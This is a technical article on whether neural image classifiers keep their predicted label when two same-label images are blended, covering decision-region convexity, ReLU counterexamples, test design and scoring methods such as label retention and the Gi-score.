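# Stability of neural network predictions when inputs with the same predicted label are mixed

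## Mixing two inputs that receive the same prediction

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "horse". Suppose a classifier returns "cat" for two photographs. Averaging them pixel by pixel produces a third image, something like a double exposure, which the classifier also labels. The photographs can be mixed in unequal proportions too. The classifier's predictions are stable under mixing to the extent that the label stays "cat" across all these mixtures.

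People train and test classifiers on a finite collection of images, but a classifier assigns a label to every possible array of pixel values, nearly all of which nobody will ever see. Blending images is an easy way to examine some of these unseen inputs, since it requires only a trained network and two images. The outcome bears on convexity, a well-understood geometric property.

### Labels, logits and neurons

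A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number, which is 3,072 dimensions for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score, or *logit*, for each label. The *predicted label* of an input x, written f(x), is the label with the highest logit. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and can serve as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the predicted label.

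The *true label* is the one an annotator gave the image, but the mixing question concerns only predicted labels. Two photographs of dogs that a classifier labels "cat" are therefore a valid same-label pair. A classifier that returned "cat" for every input would keep the label in every blend but be useless. Something close to this occurs in practice. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) reports that an untrained, randomly initialised network predicted the same class for all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes.

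The classifiers of interest are mostly neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. According to Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, the most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

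ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

A ReLU neuron is on, or active, when its output is positive, and off when its output is zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the logits are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs.

### Regions, boundaries and the line between two inputs

A label's *decision region* is the set of inputs that receive that label. A classifier with ten labels divides the input space into at most ten regions, separated by *decision boundaries*. Papers define these boundaries in two slightly different ways. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) counts a point as a boundary point if inputs with different predictions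 lie arbitrarily close to it. With two labels, the definitions usually agree. With more, they can differ, because the "cat" and "dog" logits may be equal at an image where the "truck" logit is higher than both, and no prediction changes there. The second definition is more relevant to mixing, where the question is whether the predicted label changes.

To blend two inputs x₁ and x₂, choose a *mixing weight* λ between 0 and 1 and compute

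z(λ) = (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂

The mixing weight λ is the second input's share of the blend. If a pixel has brightness 40 in the first image and 200 in the second, its brightness in the blend at λ = 0.25 is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80. As λ increases from 0 to 1, the blend moves along the straight line from x₁ to x₂ in the input space.

The question is then exact. Given f(x₁) = f(x₂), does f(z(λ)) equal that shared label for every λ from 0 to 1?

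Mixing two inputs with the same predicted label tests whether the line segment between them stays inside one decision region. Every same-label pair passes this test exactly when every decision region is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) defines convexity with the same blend formula. The equivalence follows from the definition. If every region is convex, no same-label pair can fail, and if some region is not convex, it contains two points whose segment leaves it, which are a failing pair. A single failing pair therefore proves that a region is not convex, but even a million passing pairs don't prove that every region is convex, because the next pair might fail.

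Convexity is easy to confuse with connectedness, which is a weaker property. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) defines a region as connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve, however bent, that stays inside the region. Every convex region is connected, since a straight line is a curve. A crescent is connected but not convex, because a curve inside it can join its tips but a straight line between them leaves it. Blending two inputs produces only points on the straight line between them.

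### Why a linear classifier always passes

One family of classifiers passes for every pair, and the proof is short. A linear classifier computes the logit of label k as wₖ · x + bₖ, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Label k beats a rival label j wherever its lead,

h(x) = (wₖ − wⱼ) · x + (bₖ − bⱼ),

is positive. The inputs with a positive lead form a half-space, that is, everything on one side of a flat boundary. (If the two weight vectors happen to be equal, the lead is the same everywhere, and the set is either the whole space or empty. Both are convex.)

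Now put a blend into h. Since the shares 1 − λ and λ add up to one, the constants combine correctly and

h((1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂) = (1 − λ)h(x₁) + λh(x₂)

If the lead is positive at x₁ and at x₂, the right-hand side is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive too. The half-space is therefore convex. Label k is predicted where its lead over every other label is positive, so its decision region is the intersection of several half-spaces, one for each other label. If two points lie in all of those half-spaces, so does the segment between them. The region is therefore convex, and any mixture of two inputs with the same predicted label keeps that label. Bishop gives essentially this proof in *Linear Models for Classification*.

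The averaging formula gives the size of the predicted label's lead at each blend, as well as whether the prediction holds. The lead never drops below the smaller of its values at the two original images. If "cat" leads "dog" by 4 at one image and by 1 at the other, it leads by 2.5 at an equal blend and by at least 1 everywhere on the line between them.

Part of the proof carries over to deep networks because their logits, though not linear in the pixels, are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Tětková and colleagues use this to show that the decision regions are always convex in that layer's output space. Mixing the last-hidden-layer outputs of two same-label images, instead of their pixels, therefore never changes the label. When mixing the pixels does change the label, the cause lies in the earlier layers, where the representation of a blended image need not be the blend of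 the two representations. Those layers need nonlinear activation functions to have this effect. As Huchette and colleagues point out, a network without them is equivalent to a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant), however many layers it has, so the proof above applies to it in full.

### The smallest failure

Two ReLU neurons are enough to break the guarantee. Take a classifier with a single number x as its input and two labels, A and B, with

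logit A = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
logit B = 1

For positive x the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0; for negative x the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. Logit A is therefore the absolute value of x, and the classifier predicts A when x is below −1 or above 1, and B in between.

The inputs −2 and 3 both receive label A because A's logits are 2 and 3, respectively, and the competing logit is 1 in both cases. Mixing the two inputs gives z(λ) = −2 + 5λ.

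| Mixing weight λ | Blend | Logit A | Logit B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | A |

The prediction is B for two fifths of the line, from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.6. In a linear classifier, A's lead would never fall below 1, its value at the first endpoint, but here it falls to −1 at λ = 0.4. The averaging formula fails because only the second neuron is on at −2 and only the first is on at 3. If the same neurons were on at both endpoints, the formula would hold along the whole line. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to give a guarantee for networks without bias terms.

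A classifier can be perfectly stable for one label and unstable for another, as this one is. Label B's region is the interval from −1 to 1, which is convex, so any mixture of two inputs with label B also receives label B.

With only one input, the connected sets are exactly the intervals, and intervals are convex. Label A's region could fail only by falling into two separate pieces. A second input, y, makes room for a region that is in one piece and fails anyway. Let

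logit A = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y)

and keep logit B at 1. Label B now occupies a diamond around the origin, and label A has everything outside it. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 0) both receive A, while their midpoint (0, 0) receives B. But a detour exists. Go straight from (−2, 0) to (0, 2), then straight on to (2, 0), and logit A equals 2 at every step. The region is connected, and the blend still fails.

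This second region also has a hole, where the diamond sits. Swaminathan and Akgün study the absence of such holes, a property stronger than connectedness but weaker than convexity, since the crescent has no hole but is not convex. The distinction between straight and bent paths matters for real networks. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) concluded from early measurements that the regions of a deep image classifier are connected but not convex.

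A classifier can be right to change its prediction when two inputs with the same label are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a toy problem with almost the same layout as the one-input example. The inputs are points in a plane. Points whose first coordinate lies between −2 and −1, or between 1 and 2, are truly blue, and those between −1 and 1 are truly red. A perfect classifier must change its prediction somewhere between a blue point on one side and a blue point on the other, because the path between them crosses the red region. For two photographs of cats, it seems reasonable to presume that "cat" remains the best answer for the blend, but this is a presumption about images and does not follow from the geometry.

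### Adversarial perturbations, mixup and exact fitting

Mixing tests are probably most easily confused with research on *adversarial perturbations*, which also studies when a change to the input flips the label. Burfitt and colleagues define an adversarial example for an input x as another input within a small distance ε of x that receives a different prediction. An attacker looks for the most damaging direction of change, whereas in a mixing test the second image fixes the direction, and the change is usually large enough to alter the picture completely.

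Stability under mixing and robustness to small changes do not imply each other. A classifier that predicts A whenever x is positive is linear, so it passes every mixing test, yet subtracting 0.02 from x = 0.01 flips its label. In the two-neuron example, no change smaller than 1 flips the label of the input −2, and no change smaller than 2 flips the label of the input 3, but some mixtures of the two inputs still get a different label. Trained networks do have boundaries very near their inputs. Paiton and colleagues examined 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for a series of mutually perpendicular directions, each leading to the nearest boundary they could find. In a network with ordinary training, the perturbations that changed the label became visible to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction.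 The input space has 3,072 dimensions, so the line towards another image can easily miss a boundary that is this close in only about fifty directions.

*Mixup* uses the same blend formula to train a network. The network learns from blended images paired with labels blended in the same proportions, so a mixture of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog has a target of 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". The question of whether a blend keeps its inputs' shared prediction applies to any trained classifier, including those trained without mixup.

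The word "interpolation" has two meanings in this literature. Many researchers use it for blending two inputs. Statisticians also say that a model interpolates its training data when it fits every training example exactly, and the "interpolation threshold" is the network size at which training error first reaches about zero. *Exact fitting* is a less ambiguous name for this second meaning. It constrains predictions only at the training points, not on the line between them. Suppose there are three training examples: −2 with label A, 0 with label B, and 3 with label A. The two-neuron classifier fits all three exactly but fails the mixing test for −2 and 3. A linear classifier passes every mixing test, so it cannot fit all three examples. If it predicts A at −2 and 3, it must also predict A at 0.

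## Choosing the inputs and how to mix them

Before scoring a network, a tester chooses which pairs of images to blend and how to blend them. Either choice can change the result considerably, even for the same network.

### Same predicted label or same true label

Many experimenters pair images by true label because data sets come with true labels and accuracy is easy to compute from them, but this is a different test from pairing by predicted label. The table lists four pairs of photographs and what it means for each if the classifier calls the blend "cat", assuming "dog" is the right answer for a blend of two dogs.

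| True labels | Predicted labels | Same predicted label? | Same true label? | A blend called "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog | dog, dog | yes | yes | loses the label and is wrong |
| dog, dog | cat, cat | yes | yes | keeps the label and is wrong |
| dog, dog | dog, cat | no | yes | is wrong, but had no shared label to lose |
| dog, cat | cat, cat | yes | no | keeps the label, with no single right answer |

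If a classifier labels one picture of a dog "dog" and another "cat", the pair cannot pass the test, because the prediction has to change somewhere between them, even in a linear classifier. Such pairs are common. If a classifier recognises 90 per cent of dogs and the tester pairs pictures of dogs at random, the classifier gets both right in 81 per cent of pairs, exactly one right in 18 per cent and neither in 1 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the pairs therefore contain an error before any mixing, and the resulting loss of accuracy is not evidence about the shape of decision regions.

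Selecting by predicted label removes this problem but allows pairs such as a dog and a cat that are both classified as "cat". Requiring the true labels to match as well excludes that pair, but still allows two dogs that are both classified as "cat". To exclude those too, the tester has to require a correct prediction for both images. That is probably the cleanest rule for everyday purposes, but it makes comparisons between networks uneven, because a weak network is tested only on images that are easy for it, while a strong one is also tested on harder images. Using only pairs that every network in the comparison classifies correctly avoids this.

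### Where the pairs come from

For training images, it may hardly matter whether pairs are matched by true class or by predicted label. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) paired training images by true class, but their networks had nearly perfect training accuracy, so almost every pair also shared a predicted label. For held-out images, which were not used in training, the two rules allow increasingly different pairs as the error rate grows. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) paired held-out images by true class, with 200 random pairs for each CIFAR-10 class and 50 for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues also drew held-out ImageNet images at random, but matched them by predicted label.

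Wrong labels in the training data cause a further difficulty. If an annotator has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog" and the network has memorised the mistake, the photograph counts as a correctly classified dog, but the network may well classify nearby inputs as cats. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, expected networks to misclassify blends that involve such an image. They counted this as an advantage, because they wanted to predict performance on new images and the failures would indicate how many random labels a network had fitted. For a tester interested in ordinary photographs, these failures contaminate the results, which is a reason to prefer held-out images.

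Natekar and Sharma blended inputs only within a class because even a good network will probably do badly on blends of different classes if it has never trained on blends. Performance on those blends would therefore not distinguish good networks from bad ones.

Testing every pair is rarely practical. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes Natekar and Sharma's method as using all unique pairs of training images within a class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, or about 12.5 million pairs. Natekar and Sharma found that 1 per cent of the training images gave reasonable estimates for their purpose. That leaves 50 images per class, which form 1,225 pairs. Because each image appears in 49 of these pairs, one unusual image can distort the results for all 49, and error bars that treat the pairs as independent will be too narrow.

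Random drawing is also biased toward frequently predicted labels if the tester pools all same-label pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images, so a label predicted twice as often supplies about four times as many pairs. The tester can prevent this by drawing a fixed number of pairs per label, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did per true class.

Deterministic rules can bias the result more strongly. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes a training method that mixes an image with its nearest neighbours of the same class, measured by the network's internal features. In a stability test, this rule would favour pairs that the network already represents similarly. Geng and colleagues went further and searched for pairs with the same prediction and the same active neurons. Their theorem guarantees that those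 pairs pass, so testing them checks the theorem but doesn't show how stable the network's predictions are on ordinary images.

Two inputs can also share a label only because someone has tampered with one of them. Fawzi and colleagues took an image that the network classified differently, or an image of random noise, and added a targeted perturbation r that gave it the wanted label. They used these endpoints to look for indirect paths through a decision region. In a straight blend, such an endpoint behaves oddly. If the tampered input is x₂ = u + r, then

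z(λ) = (1 − λ)x₁ + λu + λr

Blending two images equally halves the perturbation r. If r was only just large enough to make the network label a truck as a dog, half of it may be too small, though half of the picture now comes from a real dog. The outcome depends partly on how far past the decision boundary r moved the truck. Such pairs still count as same-label pairs, but a tester should score them separately from pairs of natural images.

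### Which blends to test

The result for a pair of inputs can depend on how the mixing weight λ is chosen. In the two-neuron example, blends of the inputs −2 and 3 lose the shared label when λ is between 0.2 and 0.6. If λ is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, 60 per cent of blends keep the label. If λ is fixed at 0.5, as in Natekar and Sharma's test, the only blend loses it. Schiff and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 0.5, a range in which 40 per cent of blends keep the label, or 80 per cent if the two inputs are swapped. These average to 60 per cent, so testing half the range is enough if the order of each pair is random.

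Mixup training usually draws the mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about 0.5. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, note that some related methods use the uniform distribution, which is the case α = 1. Small values of α put most weights near 0 or 1, where the blend is almost identical to one of the originals and will usually keep its label. Large values put most weights near 0.5, and at α = 1,024 the standard deviation of λ is about 0.011. Because the choice of distribution affects how often blends keep their label, a retention figure means little unless the distribution is reported with it.

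The spacing of the blends also matters. Within one pair, equal steps in λ cover equal distances, because z(λ) lies at λ times the distance between the endpoints. The same step in λ covers more distance when the endpoints are further apart. If a line is divided into fifty steps, each step is 0.2 long on a line of length 10 but 0.4 long on a line of length 20, where it is more likely to skip a narrow strip with another label. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept the distance between blends constant, typically with 50 to 100 images per line, because they wanted to measure how rapidly the output varied with distance. With constant spacing, a line twice as long gets twice as many blends, so averaging within each pair before averaging across pairs stops distant pairs from dominating the score.

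A blend can combine more than two images. With k images, the weights are k non-negative numbers that add up to one. Fawzi and colleagues tested such blends as well as pairs. A convex region contains every blend of any number of its points, because repeated two-way blending can produce all of them. A failure with five images therefore proves that the region is not convex, but it doesn't prove that any two of those images would fail as a pair, since the failure may arise only when one of the two points being blended is itself a blend.

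Finally, the tester can blend the outputs of a hidden layer and pass the result through the remaining layers. Natekar and Sharma tested blends of both pixels and first-layer outputs, as did Schiff and colleagues. A convolution, the weighted sum that an image network applies to each small patch of its input, is an affine map, so blending its outputs before the ReLU gives the same result as blending the pixels. First-layer blending is therefore a new test only if the blending happens after the ReLU. Blending at the last hidden layer can never change the label, as the previous section explained, so scores from different depths are not comparable.

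### The loss of contrast

Averaging two photographs reduces contrast, because bright areas of one partly cancel dark areas of the other. A classifier may then change its label because of the lower contrast rather than the combined content.

The standard deviation of the pixel values is a convenient measure of contrast. If both images have standard deviation σ and the correlation between their pixels is ρ, the standard deviation of the blend is

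σ × √((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ)

If two images are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), an equal blend of them has √(0.25 + 0.25) = √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of the original contrast.

| Mixing weight λ | Contrast left, ρ = 0 | Contrast left, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 87% |

An equal blend of k uncorrelated images keeps 1/√k of the contrast, or 45 per cent for five images. This fading alone should make the blend lose the shared label more often as k rises. Photographs of one class may have similar layouts, such as an animal in the centre with grass below, in which case blending them would remove less contrast.

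Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*, encountered the same loss of variance when they trained networks on blends of images from different classes. They subtracted each image's mean and divided the blend by √((1 − λ)² + λ²), which restores the variance when the images are uncorrelated. They also corrected for unequal contrast. If one image has a standard deviation of 60 and the other 20, the first contributes three times the variation to an equal blend, so their formula gives it a weight of 0.25 to make the contributions equal.

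Restoring contrast is less suitable for a stability test, because the corrected image no longer lies on the line between the endpoints and may contain impossible pixel values. A better control is to fade each endpoint by itself. For an endpoint x with mean brightness m, compute the ratio s of the blend's standard deviation to that of x, and classify

m + s(x − m)

With m = 120 and s = 0.71, a pixel of 200 becomes about 177 and a pixel of 40 becomes about 63. The picture keeps its content and mean brightness but loses exactly as much contrast as the blend did. If both faded endpoints keep the label and the blend does not, lower overall contrast alone does not explain the change. If a faded endpoint also loses the label, the cause remains uncertain. This check is useful because Geng and colleagues found that ordinary networks lose accuracy on scaled-down inputs.

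Geng and colleagues proved that multiplying the whole input by a positive number never changes the prediction of a network without bias terms. The control above also adds a constant, (1 − s)m, so their result covers it only when m is zero.

The contrast control also misses some effects of blending. *SuperMix* (2020) points out that uniform blending can suppress an important feature by averaging it with background from the other image. For example, a dog's face may fade into foliage while the contrast of the whole picture hardly changes. The control helps explain why a label changes, but even a change caused by contrast shows that the decision region is not convex, because the blend lies on the line between two inputs with the same predicted label.

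### Is a blend of two dogs still a picture of a dog?

Measuring accuracy requires a correct class for each blend, whereas label retention only compares predictions with one another. Natekar and Sharma simply gave each blend the class of its two sources. Tokozume and colleagues, however, wrote that a mixed image "loses its objectness", though they thought how a machine processes the blend matters more than how people see it.

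In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 participants 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 images, named the two classes in each, and asked for the proportions. Participants' average confidence was 0.79 when one image had nine tenths of the weight and 0.63 for equal blends. In a follow-up, eight participants said what they saw without being told the classes, and they assigned 38.3 per cent of their probability to classes that were not in the blend. This figure is rough, because only two people judged each of the 100 blends and CIFAR-10 images are so small that they are hard to read even before blending.

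People did better with larger photographs. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) showed participants equal blends of two ImageNet photographs for a tenth of a second. Participants recognised only one of the two objects in 70.5 per cent of trials, both in 6.0 per cent and neither in 23.2 per cent. The strength of the edges in each image was the best single predictor of which object they recognised.

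Both studies blended images of different categories, so neither measured how people see a blend of two dogs. If Gruber and colleagues' figures carried over, a viewer would pick out at least one of the dogs about three times in four, and would answer "dog" in either case. That estimate seems reasonable for large photographs, but two overlapping dogs might also look like a six-legged animal, or like nothing recognisable. A tester who needs a true label for such blends should show a sample of them to people without naming the class.

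A blend might even look like a clear example of something else. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this *manifold intrusion*, where the "manifold" is the set of all valid inputs, each with one true label. In one of their examples, a blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8. Mixup training would label it half "1" and half "5", which conflicts with the real 8s in the data. Their proof that a conflict must follow relies on the two sources having different labels, which makes the blended label a mixture, while every valid input has a single label. Blending two dogs gives the label "dog", so a blend that happens to be a valid picture of a dog causes no conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore expected intrusion to be less likely if same-label pairs were allowed.

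It remains possible, as the toy problem with blue and red points in the previous section showed.

In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens with images by measuring how close near-equal blends came to real images of classes other than the two in the blend. The smallest distances to training images were 11.4 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. The researchers judged these distances far too large to force a conflict, given how steeply a deep network's output can change, and took the result as evidence against Guo and colleagues' suggestion that such conflicts harm accuracy on these benchmarks. The pairs were random, and *SynerMix* (2024) notes that random pairing on CIFAR-10 joins two images of the same class only about one time in ten, so the distances mostly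 describe mixed-class blends. They also measure only pixel-by-pixel closeness to existing images, and a blend can resemble an 8 without being close to any 8 in the data set.

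## Scoring how well the prediction holds

A mixing test produces a table of predictions, with one row for each pair of images and one column for each mixing weight. Most published scores reduce this table to a single number, and different scores can give very different results for the same network. In the invented table below, the classifier predicts "cat" for both unmixed images in each of the four pairs, and the tester has mixed each pair at five weights.

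| Pair | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | cat | dog | cat |

### Label retention and whole-line retention

The *label retention rate* is the share of cells that keep the shared label. For N pairs and m mixing weights,

R = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f(zᵢ(λⱼ)) = f(x₁ᵢ)]

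where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here 14 of the 20 cells say "cat", so R is 70 per cent. Tětková and colleagues use this score under the name "Euclidean convexity", with ten evenly spaced points per line. The endpoints should stay out of the count because they keep their label by construction. Including them here would raise the rate to 22 out of 28, or 79 per cent, without adding any information.

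An average like this does not show how the failures are distributed. A rate of 80 per cent could mean that every pair loses the label on a fifth of its line, or that a fifth of the pairs lose it at every blend and the rest never do. *Whole-line retention*, W, is the fraction of pairs that keep the label at every point. It is 0 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. In the table, only pair 1 keeps the label throughout, so W is 25 per cent.

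W can never exceed R, since a pair that passes everywhere contributes fully to both. The gap between them depends on how much of the line the failing pairs keep. If that share is r on average, then

R = W + (1 − W)r

In the table, 0.70 = 0.25 + 0.75r, where r is the share of blends on which the failing pairs keep the label, so r is 60 per cent. Both figures are worth reporting because W alone does not distinguish a pair that fails at one blend in a hundred from a pair that fails at all of them.

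W also depends on the grid of mixing weights. Checking only some of the points can lead to missed failures but not false ones, so the measured W is an upper limit on the true fraction for the pairs tested. If a strip with another label takes up 2 per cent of a line, ten evenly spaced interior points, which are about 9 per cent of the line apart, have only about a 22 per cent chance of hitting it. A hundred such points will always hit it. Adding points halfway between the existing ones shows whether the first grid was too coarse, because W will then drop noticeably. A coarse grid affects R much less, since it doesn't bias R in one direction. For ReLU networks, exact methods can check the whole line.

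### The midpoint, the margin and the number of label changes

The cheapest score uses a single column. *Midpoint accuracy* is the fraction of equal blends that the network assigns to the true class of their two sources. Natekar and Sharma compute the corresponding error,

C = Σₖ (share of midpoint blends in class k that the network gets wrong)

The formula adds the class error rates instead of averaging them, so C ranges from 0 to the number of classes. For example, ten classes with 20 per cent error each give C = 2, not 0.2. A tie between the true class and another class counts as an error.

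The midpoint column in the table gives a score of 50 per cent, assuming the images really show cats. Pair 4 passes at the midpoint but loses the label on both sides of it, so passing there is no evidence that the rest of the line passes. The midpoint is a reasonable choice if the tester can try only one blend, because it is the point furthest from its nearer endpoint.

A yes-or-no prediction also conceals how close the decision was. Natekar and Sharma therefore tried a *margin* as well, which estimates how far a blend z lies from the boundary between labels i and j:

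d ≈ (logitᵢ(z) − logitⱼ(z)) / ‖∇logitᵢ(z) − ∇logitⱼ(z)‖

The numerator is the lead of label i, and the denominator is the rate at which that lead changes in its steepest direction. This estimate of the margin is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network, because the slope may change before the boundary. Computing it requires gradients as well as predictions.

Another option is to count how often the label changes between neighbouring points on a line, endpoints included. The four pairs in the table have 0, 2, 2 and 4 changes. A same-label pair can never have exactly one change, because the label must change back by the end of the line. This count distinguishes pair 4, which leaves the "cat" region twice, from pair 3, which leaves it once. But it doesn't measure how much of the line loses the label. Pairs 2 and 3 both have two changes, although pair 2 loses the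 label at one blend and pair 3 at three.

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019, *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*) divide the number of changes by the number of points on the line, so the score depends on how finely the line is sampled. Pair 2 would score 2/7, or 0.29, on the seven points used here, but 0.02 on a grid of 101 points if the finer grid revealed no further changes. The plain count, reported with the spacing between points, is easier to interpret. Karimi and colleagues' values are also not a benchmark for lines between ordinary photographs, because they drew their lines between artificial inputs generated very close to a decision boundary.

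The source of the images also affects this count. In the experiments of *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), lines between test images were more likely than lines between training images to cross a boundary more than once.

### Response curves and the Gi-score

A *response curve* gives, for each mixing weight, the fraction of pairs whose mixture the network classifies correctly or, in the label-retention version, the fraction whose mixture keeps the shared label. In the table above, the retention curve is 100, 50, 50, 50 and 100 per cent.

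Schiff and colleagues argued that a tester doesn't know in advance which mixing weight will be informative, and that two networks may reach the same accuracy at the midpoint by different routes. They found real examples of this among trained networks. The following invented networks, P and Q, show the effect:

| Mixing weight λ | Accuracy, P | Accuracy, Q | Running area, P | Running area, Q | Running area, unaffected network |
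|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.12375 | 0.11875 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.24375 | 0.22750 | 0.250 |
| 0.375 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35750 | 0.33063 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46250 | 0.43125 | 0.500 |

Midpoint accuracy is 0.80 for both networks, but a little mixing lowers Q's accuracy far more than P's. The *Gi-score*, which Schiff and colleagues modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, quantifies this difference in three steps.

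1. Find the running area under the response curve up to each mixing weight. The trapezoid rule treats the curve as straight between neighbouring points, so each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights. P's first strip is 0.125 × (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.12375, and its second is 0.125 × (0.98 + 0.94)/2 = 0.12, for a running total of 0.24375.
2. Plot the running area as a new curve and find the area under that, again by the trapezoid rule. For P it is 0.125 × (0.12375 + 0.24375 + 0.35750 + 0.46250/2) = 0.11953. For Q it is 0.11156. A network that mixing does not affect has an accuracy of 1 throughout, and its area is 0.125.
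3. Divide the shortfall from the unaffected network by the unaffected network's area.

Gi(P) = (0.125 − 0.11953)/0.125 ≈ 0.044

Gi(Q) = (0.125 − 0.11156)/0.125 ≈ 0.108

A lower score means more stable predictions, so P does better. *Gi and Pal Scores* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, leaves out the division. On that definition, P scores about 0.0055 and Q about 0.0134. The ranking is the same, but the values are one-eighth as large, so a Gi-score should be reported with its definition.

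Taking an area twice may seem roundabout. If A(λ) is the accuracy at mixing weight λ and L is the largest weight tested, exchanging the order of the two integrals gives

Gi = (2/L²) ∫₀ᴸ (L − λ)(1 − A(λ)) dλ

The Gi-score is therefore a weighted average of the accuracy lost. The weight is greatest at λ = 0 (no mixing) and falls steadily to zero at λ = L. With the five points used here, the loss at λ = 0.125 counts for 37.5 per cent, at 0.25 for 25 per cent, at 0.375 for 12.5 per cent and at 0.5 for about 3 per cent. Errors on the unmixed images count for the remaining 22 per cent.

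With this weighting, if P's midpoint accuracy fell from 0.80 to zero, its Gi-score would rise only from 0.044 to 0.069, which is still better than Q's. On a finer grid, the midpoint would have even less effect. The Gi-score therefore measures how soon predictions start to fail and is almost unaffected by accuracy on equal blends. Midpoint accuracy measures that directly, which may be why Schiff and colleagues' best predictor of performance on new images, averaged over their tasks, combined the two.

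Errors that have nothing to do with mixing also raise the Gi-score. A network that is 90 per cent accurate at every mixing weight, including zero, gets 0.10, which is close to Q's score. Schiff and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they mixed training images, which their networks classified almost perfectly. With held-out images, a tester can plot label retention instead of accuracy, so every network's curve starts at 1.

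The published algorithm reshuffles the images before each mixing weight, so different points on the curve come from different pairs. This doesn't affect the averages, but it makes whole-line retention impossible to compute. Using the same pairs at every weight takes no more computation, and it lets the tester compute every score in this section that concerns lines, provided the outputs are saved.

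Schiff and colleagues also proposed a *Pal-score*, named after the Palma ratio, another measure of inequality. It divides the area under the running-area curve from step 2 for the top 60 per cent of mixing weights (0.2 to 0.5) by the area for the bottom 10 per cent (0 to 0.05). The score is 84 if mixing doesn't affect accuracy, and lower if accuracy falls as mixing increases. Because the score is a ratio, a network with 50 per cent accuracy at every mixing weight also scores 84. Schiff and colleagues considered the score suitable only when accuracy falls more or less steadily.

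### Oscillation along a line

All the scores so far except the margin use only the winning label. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used the softmax probabilities instead, and asked how rapidly they fluctuate along a line. A Fourier transform rewrites a curve as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For label k and frequency f, the size of the wave is

|Σₜ pₖ(t) e^(−2πift)|

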